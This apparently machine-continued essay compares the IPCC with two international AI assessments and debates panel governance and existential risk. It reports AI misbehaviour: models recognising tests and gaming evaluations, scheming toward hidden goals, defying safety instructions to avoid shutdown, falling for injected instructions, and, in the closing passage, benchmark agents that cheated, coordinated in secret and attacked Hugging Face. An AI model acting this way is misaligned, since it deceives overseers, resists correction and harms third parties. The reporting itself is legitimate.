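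Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They wanted to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. They sort the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

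### The UN panel's mandate

Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, traces the UN AI Panel to a recommendation by an advisory body to the Secretary-General. Governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, and its record shows that it did so without a vote.

In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a requirement much like the IPCC's neutrality rule. It may also publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", whereas IPCC authors need governments' agreement for every special report.

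The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's work. This limit became stricter as governments negotiated. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The third revision added that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. In the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, the panel's activities were "limited to the non-military domain", and the final text kept this wording.

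The limit appears in the preamble rather than in the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks, but the panel treats it as binding. Its first report leaves out military uses of AI, autonomous weapons, and the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. The panel could not assess the danger of an army losing control of an AI weapon, although it could assess the same failure in a system that ran a power grid.

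### Who sits on it, and who voted against

Governments had more say in choosing the panel's members than they have in its text. The Secretary-General had to issue an open call and recommend 40 people, giving "due consideration" to people nominated by states, and the General Assembly then appointed the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Morse and colleagues had suggested barring people who work for AI companies from the main committee of their proposed panel, but the resolution does not bar them. Minkara lists the private sector and government among the members' backgrounds.

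More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected strongly to the panel's creation and requested a recorded vote on the appointments. According to the United Nations record, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly has 193 members (AP, 2026), so 72 did not take part. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

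The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, although the United States voted against the panel. The members' terms run until February 2029.

### How the panel wrote its first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person, which took place in Madrid in April according to its report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely later. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone would have taken longer than the panel had to produce its report.

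The members had full discretion over the content. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Staff of the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text and answered to the panel on substance. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind.

The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point in it. A finding therefore needed wide support among the 40 members, but the panel does not explain how it measured support or what happened to findings that fell short. The panel understands its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. It does so most clearly on the economy, where it sets out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

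The speed led to inconsistencies in the text. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics chapter the figure is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this discrepancy.

Some of the panel's sentences also come close to the prescriptions that the mandate rules out, such as "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". At the IPCC, some delegation would almost certainly have challenged that sentence before publication.

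Governments can still influence the panel in other ways. They may question its co-chairs up to twice a year in the General Assembly, and the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from them. They can also close it down, because the resolution lets the Assembly decide on the panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. The decision could come more than a year before the first members' terms end.

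### Seven domains

The preliminary report has a chapter of findings for each of seven domains. One or two findings from each give an idea of its range:

- **AI science, advances and trajectories.** Progress in capabilities has not slowed and may be accelerating.
- **Science, health, education and agriculture.** In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in practice exercises by 48%, and a tutor designed to give hints raised them by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment.
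- **Economic implications.** American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment, of about 15%. Danish data show almost no effect.
- **Security, systems and environment.** Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code could trick widely used AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. AI's use of energy and water is growing, and nobody yet measures it in a standard way.
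- **Human rights, information and democracy.** Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones do.
- **Culture, autonomy and child safety.** Most of the world's 7,000 or more languages remain badly served. Machine translation from Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
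- **Management, governance and reliability.** More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure whether they work.

A few paragraphs of the report cover loss of control. Most of the report would be irrelevant to a reader interested mainly in existential risk, but a health minister in a poor country might find it more useful than the Safety Report.

### Loss of control and catastrophic harm

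Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and give it its own section. They are somewhat cautious about emerging risks in general, writing that some already cause documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise".

Several of Bengio and colleagues' findings bear on whether people could keep control of AI. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected until after release. Bengio and colleagues also think it plausible that progress will slow by 2030, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Dramatic acceleration could happen if AI began to speed up AI research.

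The UN panel uses stronger language. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot manage this adequately. It gives three reasons:

1. A model may pretend to share its developers' goals, or scheme to achieve others.
2. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes the result unreliable.
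3. Developers increasingly use AI to write their code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

The panel adds that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It considers keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.

The panel writes that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not define "catastrophic" or mention human extinction. Its first examples are novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation or biotechnology, followed by the control of autonomous systems. Some of these could kill very large numbers of people, while others would be serious but familiar crimes.

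It also gives no probability of an existential catastrophe, or of a lesser one. Bengio and colleagues also describe severity and likelihood in words in their overview of the risks. The 2026 Safety Report, however, draws on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes.

Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel has no fixed vocabulary for certainty. "May", "could" and "evidence is accumulating" have only their everyday meanings, so readers cannot tell how confident the members are that the risk of losing control grows significantly. The panel's paragraph on loss of control cites no source. In another chapter, the panel writes that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped, citing a 2015 paper.

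Loose wording can also change as other people repeat it. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) summarised the panel's message as a warning that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report made the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also went further than the report. In a separate message, described in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, they expressed deep concern that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks". They were free to give their own view, but many readers will not distinguish it from the panel's.

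### The two assessments beside the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Governments and others nominate authors; an elected Bureau of scientists selects them | The chair leads an independent writing team; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
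| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years, and occasional special reports | About once a year since 2025 | Once a year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Scope | Human-caused climate change, its impacts and possible responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
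| Use of literature | Priority to peer-reviewed work; no blogs or social media | Existing research, including AI companies' security analyses | Existing research, including preprints, company reports and blog posts |

Both AI assessments are much faster than the IPCC's because they don't require government approval, but governments have therefore committed themselves to much less. A government that dislikes the UN panel's findings can reply that it never agreed to them, which is much harder to say of an IPCC summary.

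The rules on which literature an assessment can use affect its speed almost as much. The UN panel's report includes a long passage on the ability of new AI models to find flaws in software. The passage relies heavily on reports that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026 about its own model, Mythos, and on a May post on a Mozilla developers' blog. According to the post, the number of security bugs fixed in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel published this less than two months later, while IPCC authors could not have used the blog.

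Without such sources, the panel would have missed one of the most important developments of the year. But the main source on what Mythos could do was the company that built it. The panel itself complains elsewhere in the report that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

### The Geneva dialogue and the panel's plans

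The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the preliminary report, which was meant to give participants a common scientific starting point. The United Nations expected more than 30 of the 40 panel members to attend.

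*Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes Bengio as saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. He called for a coordinated international and democratic approach.

Governments could not approve or amend the panel's report in Geneva. The resolution provides for a presentation of the report, discussions by theme and a summary that the meeting's two co-chairs write, so governments did not have to negotiate a common text. The most direct advice to them came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who is not required to avoid policy. When the report came out, he told them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

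The panel will present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The co-chairs must also consult governments to find "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the review that may decide the panel's future. By then the panel may have published only one annual report besides the preliminary one.

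Before that, the panel plans to publish thematic briefs. It names as possible subjects the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, along with AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list does not include loss of control, but the panel does not present it as complete. A brief on the environment would probably cover the energy use and emissions of data centres, which the IPCC may also assess. The panel could publish that brief years before AR7 is finished.

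### People and evidence in common

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Mila reports that several other members of its community contributed to the UN panel's report. At least three other panel members have worked on the Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers for the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran is one of its listed authors. The UN also nominates one of the Safety Report's advisers.

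The overlap is useful because people who work on both assessments can avoid duplicating work, and the 2026 Safety Report left several subjects to the UN panel. But governments should not count similar warnings in the two reports as independent opinions. The UN panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including on how AI systems may diverge from human goals and on the weakness of current governance.

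The UN panel also borrowed the Safety Report's central idea, the "evidence dilemma", but changed its emphasis. The Safety Report warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel keeps the warning about waiting, but its only objection to acting too early is that decisions made now would have "insufficient scientific grounding".

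## The case against copying the IPCC

Critics of an IPCC for AI disagree about what should happen instead. Some oppose any international panel because they think it would politicise the subject and hold the technology back. Others want a panel with different rules about who controls it and a clearer account of the companies that build AI. Both groups can point to a dispute over dates that the IPCC's member governments began in 2024 and still have not settled.

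### Consensus and alarm

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, two writers at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked the idea of an IPCC for AI. James Broughel's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats complaints that the IPCC presses scientists to conform, marginalises sceptics, and plays down uncertainty and good news. It also repeats the complaint that governments can stack the IPCC's author teams with scientists who share their ideology. Jessica Melugin, in an opinion piece for Fox News, objects that political representatives help write the final reports and that the summaries sensationalise the science. She thinks a similar panel on AI would give lawmakers a skewed picture, which could greatly damage the industry.

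Some of this is right. The IPCC's own guidance warns authors about groupthink, and governments do bargain over the summaries, though the authors keep control of the much longer chapters. But governments often push for milder text, the opposite of the pressure Melugin describes. Quartz reports that when governments negotiated a summary for AR6, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway watered down language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the finding that emissions must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C. These are only three cases, but a procedure that lets any government object to any sentence seems more likely to produce caution than alarm.

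Melugin's complaint about extreme scenarios is stronger. Emissions after 2005 grew more slowly than in most of the baseline scenarios, and the modellers working on AR7 have dropped the old highest emissions path as implausible. However, research groups produced those scenarios, and government approval played no part in producing them. An AI panel would have the same trouble with forecasts whether or not governments voted on its text.

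The charge about author teams is hard to reconcile with the selection of American scientists for AR7. The US government nominated no authors for the three volumes, yet 55 of the authors work at US institutions because other bodies could nominate them, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. Governments influence who writes the reports, but in this case an unwilling government could not keep its country's scientists out.

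Broughel also fears that a panel would grow into a regulator that approves advanced models before companies may sell them. He points to the agreement at Bletchley under which eight companies would let governments supervise tests of their models. Three years later, neither of the two international assessments of AI can approve or block a model.

### National rivalry and the knowledge problem

Melugin's other objections would apply even to a panel that reported the science perfectly. She argues that the United States is in a race with China, and that China would put its own interests first on AI, as it does on coal. She also does not trust the European Union, which had fined Amazon, Google and Meta a total of about $10 billion. She cannot imagine either China or the EU judging American AI companies impartially.

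A panel that assesses research cannot impose fines, so the comparison with European regulators is loose. But governments do pursue their interests inside scientific bodies, as in the AR7 dispute. This is a stronger reason to limit their control over a panel than to have no panel, since scientists could write the reports without governments.

She also cites the "knowledge problem", the idea that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among too many people for any committee to gather it. Engineers, users and entrepreneurs each know a small part of what AI can do, and she thinks markets combine those parts better than planners can. This is a strong argument against letting a panel direct the development of AI, but a much weaker one against a panel that only describes the evidence, because lawmakers will make decisions about AI anyway and would otherwise rely on what companies tell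 them. Markets also account poorly for harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product. Within the 2023 proposals, the knowledge problem is the strongest objection to the plan to have a panel predict when AI would reach particular milestones.

### The dispute over the AR7 timetable

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed which reports AR7 would include and set the Synthesis Report for 2029. They could not agree on when the three Working Group volumes should appear, either there or at later meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. In the six earlier cycles, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, governments took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable. By December 2026, AR7 had gone almost three and a half years without a timetable.

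The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of countries' progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. It informs the next round of national climate targets. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028, and governments disagree about whether all three volumes should be ready by then.

The IPCC anticipated this problem. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three options the Panel considered in 2017 for fitting its reports to the stocktakes. The Panel could shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway, or keep it at seven and add special reports. The group that studied these options deadlocked.

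In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa started with two rival approaches, arrived at seven possible timetables and cut them to four. The last column below shows the time since AR7 began in July 2023.

| Timetable | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Time to last volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from the Working Groups' Co-Chairs | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 5 years 2 months |
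| Another plan to finish in 2028 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 5 years 3 months |
| Plan to finish in early 2029 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 5 years 7 months |
| Plan based on Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 6 years |

The two sides' proposed dates for the last volume are therefore at most ten months apart, and they have argued for much longer than that. Each side can also cite a precedent, since the Co-Chairs' plan would take about as long from the start of the cycle as the Fourth Assessment did, and the Saudi and Indian plan about as long as the Fifth.

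### Who wants what

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. They say the stocktake needs current evidence on impacts and on ways to cut emissions, the subjects of the two volumes in dispute. Just before the Addis Ababa session, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries criticised "entrenched interests" in a letter described in AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

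On the other side, Asianet Newsable, citing the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as supporters of 2029 for Working Groups II and III. They give several reasons:

- **Time to review.** Saudi Arabia says governments with few staff cannot handle overlapping reviews and approval sessions held close together.
- **Research from developing countries.** India wants their scientists to have a real part in the work. A later timetable would also allow a later cut-off date for literature, which would help researchers who find it harder to publish in journals.
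- **The IPCC's role.** India and Saudi Arabia argue that the panel has a wider purpose than supplying the stocktake. Russia has said that such inputs are not the key to the IPCC's success.

Kenya also wants more time, mainly so that developing countries can take part properly. China's position is less clear. AFP counts it among the countries pushing for 2029, but Europa Press reports that at the COP31 summit in November it backed Kenya's request for more time and resources, while Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake.

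Critics think many of these reasons are a pretext. France has complained of attempts to delay the reports "arbitrarily", and Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia notes that mostly the same countries have slowed talks on cutting emissions. De Pryck, who has studied the IPCC's approval sessions, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also considers some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate.

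The positions of the poorest countries count against the argument from capacity. The least developed countries have the fewest people to review drafts, yet as a group they want the reports in 2028. Zambia suggested that the IPCC could meet that date and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving them more support. On the other hand, India and South Africa offered a compromise in Hangzhou. The proposed schedule had all three volumes out in 2028, and the two countries offered to keep Working Group I in that year but delay Working Group III until April 2029. Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025), in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, quote an Indian delegate who called the offer a display of flexibility and blamed developed countries for rejecting it. Probably some governments want to keep the reports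 out of the stocktake and others really do need more time, and a rule of consensus lets the first group delay the reports by citing the second group's needs.

### From Addis Ababa to Singapore

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that governments needed to agree on a timetable by the end of 2026. Until then the Panel could budget one year at a time, because the competing timetables required the same early meetings. The timetables diverge in 2027, so a budget for that year would partly decide between them.

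The Addis Ababa session ran from 12 to 16 October. Skea suspended it on the Friday evening with neither a timetable nor a budget, and called the outcome a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Small delegations were already having to leave, and many of them had missed the final decisions in Hangzhou, where the session overran by more than 30 hours, so the least developed countries supported the suspension. In November, IPCC authors warned about the shortage of money and the missing timetable in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

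Governments met again online on 1 December and reached a deal early on 4 December. They agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief reported in *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) that Robert Vautard, a Co-Chair of Working Group I, called that announcement "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief had also heard that the deal covered work only up to the Singapore meeting and left other milestones open.

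The dispute has so far done less damage than the headlines suggest. Authors have kept drafting, and Skea said in the spring of 2026 that it had not held up the science. But the scientists are volunteers, and they still do not know when their work will end. A once-routine decision, a consensus requirement and a few governments willing to hold out were enough to cause this, which is worrying for anyone designing an AI panel.

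### Where the United States stands in the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among non-UN organisations, although two UN bodies founded it.

The IPCC has no formal exit procedure. Any country that belongs to the UN or the WMO may take part, so a government withdraws by staying away, and a later one can return without a new treaty. The United States had already begun to stay away in 2025, when it missed the Hangzhou session in March, its first absence since 1988, and then the Lima session in October. It paid nothing that year. NASA also ended the contract for staff who supported Working Group III.

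US funding may be harder to replace than US delegates. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, which is more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. American universities and philanthropists have helped pay for US authors' travel, but the US government will have no say over the AR7 summaries unless it returns.

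The US withdrawal from the IPCC weakens the argument that giving governments control over an AI panel would keep powerful states in it. The Reagan administration helped to create the IPCC partly because it wanted governments to have that control. The Trump administration could have objected to every line of the AR7 summaries, but it chose to leave anyway. It also voted against the members of the UN AI Panel, whose text it had no vote on. A veto evidently does not keep a government in a panel if the government objects to the panel's whole subject or purpose.

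### The pace of AI and the length of a cycle

An IPCC cycle lasts five to seven years, but the evidence on AI can change greatly in one. The UN AI Panel cited figures showing that Firefox developers fixed between 14 and 21 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in a typical month of 2025, as AI models became better at finding them. This measure covers only one product, and it also depends on how hard the developers were looking. But a government that relied on the 2025 figure would have badly underestimated what attackers could soon do with the same tools.

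An AI panel that followed the AR7 timetable would have begun work in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and agreed its outline in March 2025. Its authors, chosen in August 2025, could have added the Firefox result to their drafts. But governments would not have approved the first volume until the spring of 2028, two years after the jump, or the last one until between September 2028 and July 2029.

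The IPCC can publish special reports between its main assessments, but these also take years. Governments included one on cities in the AR7 work plan in January 2024, and they will consider the finished text in March 2027. If a panel took three years over a special report on AI, few people would still be using the systems it described.

Speed matters less for some questions. It may take years of data to learn whether AI reduces employment among young workers, or whether safety laws change what companies do, and a slow review of these questions could be better than a fast one. An AI panel could reasonably update its findings on capabilities every few months and its findings on society less often.

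### Whether annual reports and expert control solve the problem

The two existing AI assessments seem to avoid these problems because they report about once a year and let experts decide the wording. These separate features solve different problems.

The AR7 dispute is about schedules and money. No government in Addis Ababa was objecting to a finding, because there were no final findings yet. An AI panel could therefore keep government approval of its summary and still avoid this kind of deadlock if its founding rules fixed the publication dates. The resolution that created the UN AI Panel does this by requiring a report every year, so governments do not have to agree on the date each time.

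Approval still slows a panel down. Much of the argument for 2029 is about the time governments need to review and approve the volumes, and it would be much weaker without approval sessions. Majority voting also helps avoid delays. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by a vote, despite American opposition. Under the IPCC's practice of consensus, the United States alone could have held up the appointments.

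Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is less confident that independence solves the problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a panel loses its scientific credibility when governments are too involved, but that findings produced in complete isolation from governments may be irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC handles this by giving governments, elected scientists and authors separate tasks. This elaborate structure is partly why its reports take years, but many people check them. Oweke points out that the UN panel's short thematic briefs will get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

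During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to be loosely linked to the panel, with some guidance over its administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Distrust among developing countries was one reason for making the IPCC intergovernmental, and an expert-run AI panel could lose their trust too, however widely it recruits its members.

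Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. Four out of 40 members cannot outvote the rest, but under a rule of broad consensus they may not need a majority to influence the panel's conclusions. The resolution also left the panel's working methods vague, because governments could not agree on more detailed ones. The IPCC's rules, which its member governments decide together, are slow to use, but they at least allow an outsider to see how a disputed sentence came to be included in a report.

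Governments have also kept control of the UN panel, which they can still close. A government that dislikes the findings cannot block a report, so it may try to weaken the panel. Trump's order on international organisations also covers the United Nations University, whose staff helped draft the panel's first report.

### Whether neutral language hides the companies responsible

The UN panel's first report also drew criticism for its wording. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Tech Policy Press), Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel left out the people who build AI because it was trying to be neutral.

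His best evidence is the UN panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also left out the phrase but described AI systems as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. The UN panel's definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

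Salvaggio finds the same habit in the panel's account of harm. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter and agree with users. He replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then chose to release the models. Policymakers who know this can regulate the training or the release, but the panel's description alone gives them no obvious place to start.

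This is a good criticism of the wording, and the panel could easily act on it by naming the developer and the training method wherever the evidence identifies them. The panel already does some of this. It calls for legal incentives for companies to develop safer systems, and Salvaggio himself quotes a finding that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm.

Salvaggio goes too far when he treats unexpected behaviour as something developers engineered. A drug company is responsible for a side effect it did not intend, but doctors still need to know that the effect was unintended and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Similarly, developers can be fully responsible for a model that resists shutdown even if they do not understand why it does so. Salvaggio also calls warnings of existential risk free advertising for the industry. They may have that effect, but this has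 no bearing on whether they are correct.

Salvaggio offers the IPCC as a model because its reports attribute global warming to human activity. But "human activity" is about as general as saying that people build AI. Government approval has made it harder for the IPCC to be more specific, as shown by the fights over the words "fossil fuel" and over grouping emissions by countries' income. If governments approved an AI report line by line, those with large AI industries would probably resist sentences that blamed their companies. The AI panel's experts are much freer to write what Salvaggio wants.

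### What a panel loses without government approval

The main benefit of approval is that governments find it harder to dispute the findings later. *Klimawandel* (2026), by the news agency dpa, describes approved IPCC findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, saw this benefit in the first global stocktake, when IPCC scientists came to the workshops and pushed back on countries' claims that contradicted the reports. He thinks this helped to establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap.

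The AR7 dispute is evidence that approval matters. If some governments have spent six sessions delaying the new volumes to keep them out of the second stocktake, they must expect those volumes to make their position harder to defend.

Still, the phrase "approved by all governments" overstates how many take part. About 60 member countries miss any given session, according to Skea, and only 124 of the 195 members sent delegates to Hangzhou. Absent governments have accepted the text only in the sense that they could have come and objected. Approval also does not make governments act. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate secretariat staff member, told Carbon Brief that delivering reports earlier would put more pressure on countries in the stocktake but would not change their basic calculations of interest.

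Unapproved reports can also be useful. Governments submitted many of them to the first stocktake, including annual UN studies of the gap between pledges and targets, and analysis from the International Energy Agency and Oxfam. De Pryck expects governments to submit such reports again if AR7 comes out late. Hare worries that less reliable work would be submitted too, and that nobody would have the standing to reject it. AI policy is already in that position, with company reports, academic papers and two international assessments that no government has approved.

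For now this does fairly little harm to AI policy, because there is no treaty or stocktake on AI in which a delegation could hold others to an agreed finding. The harm would grow if governments began to negotiate binding limits on advanced systems. A government that wanted to avoid them could then reject the UN panel's account of the danger, and nobody could point to a text it had accepted.

Governments could reduce that risk without putting the annual report to a vote. Every few years, or when they needed it for a negotiation, they could approve a short list of findings that the experts had already published. The experts would keep control of their reports, and a dispute would delay only the list. But the vote would bind only the governments that took part, and most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which has left the IPCC and opposed the UN AI Panel.

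## Whether existential risk from AI can be assessed scientifically

Even a panel with good rules and enough money might find that the evidence on the gravest AI risks supports no conclusions. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, doubts that such claims are scientific. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, unlike a religious argument.

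### What climate science has that AI risk lacks

Climate scientists share a well-tested body of physics. Carbon dioxide traps heat the same way in every country and decade. Scientists also have thermometer records from the 19th century onwards and ice cores that go back hundreds of thousands of years, so they can compare a model's results for the past with what happened.

Researchers who study AI risk have no theory comparable to the physics behind climate models. They can observe what an AI system does, but they can't predict from its design how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Their records of capable AI agents cover only a few years, and the systems change with each generation. Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe against past ones, because there have been none.

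An event that has never happened has no base rate, or past frequency, from which to estimate its probability. People have built AI systems for about 70 years without an existential catastrophe, but we can infer very little about the risk from that. A constant risk of 4.2% a year would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of 70 years without a catastrophe, and it would make one about 96% likely by 2100. The record is also consistent with a risk of zero. The risk has surely not been constant either, since the programs of the 1950s could not have threatened anyone.

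The contrast with AI is less sharp for much of the IPCC's other work. Working Groups II and III assess how societies and economies respond to climate change. They have no laws of physics to rely on for this, and past projections of growth have often been wrong. The lack of a settled theory is therefore a reason for low confidence in findings about AI, but the subject can still be assessed.

### Which outcome a probability refers to

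People who argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe often have different outcomes in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how the catastrophe would reach people spread across the world who depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An estimate also needs a time frame, because avoiding extinction for ten years is different from avoiding it for good.

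These details easily get lost. The L.A. Times article says Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but the summary at the top of the article says "this decade", which has only about three years left.

A claim about extinction from AI may be impossible to test directly, but many of the steps it depends on can be tested. In one scenario, an AI system designs a deadly virus and tricks people into making it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that this would probably fail because the ingredients, temperature and order of steps all have to be right. Biologists can investigate that objection without waiting for a catastrophe.

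### What laboratory tests can support

A single test can show that a behaviour is possible. For example, the UN AI Panel reports that some AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It is much harder to show that a system is safe. If a system never acts outside its instructions in 1,000 trials, and the trials resemble real use, testers can be 95% confident that it does so in less than about 0.3% of cases. That could still mean up to about 3,000 violations in a million uses.

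Even this limit does not hold if the system recognises tests and behaves better in them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this among the weaknesses of current tests, along with under-reporting and the lack of a standard format for comparing results. It concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and that they provide little evidence of how likely or how harmful its use would be.

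### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software, when some of the agents carried out a real attack. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

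OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found traces of one another in a shared software store. Most of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them started a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

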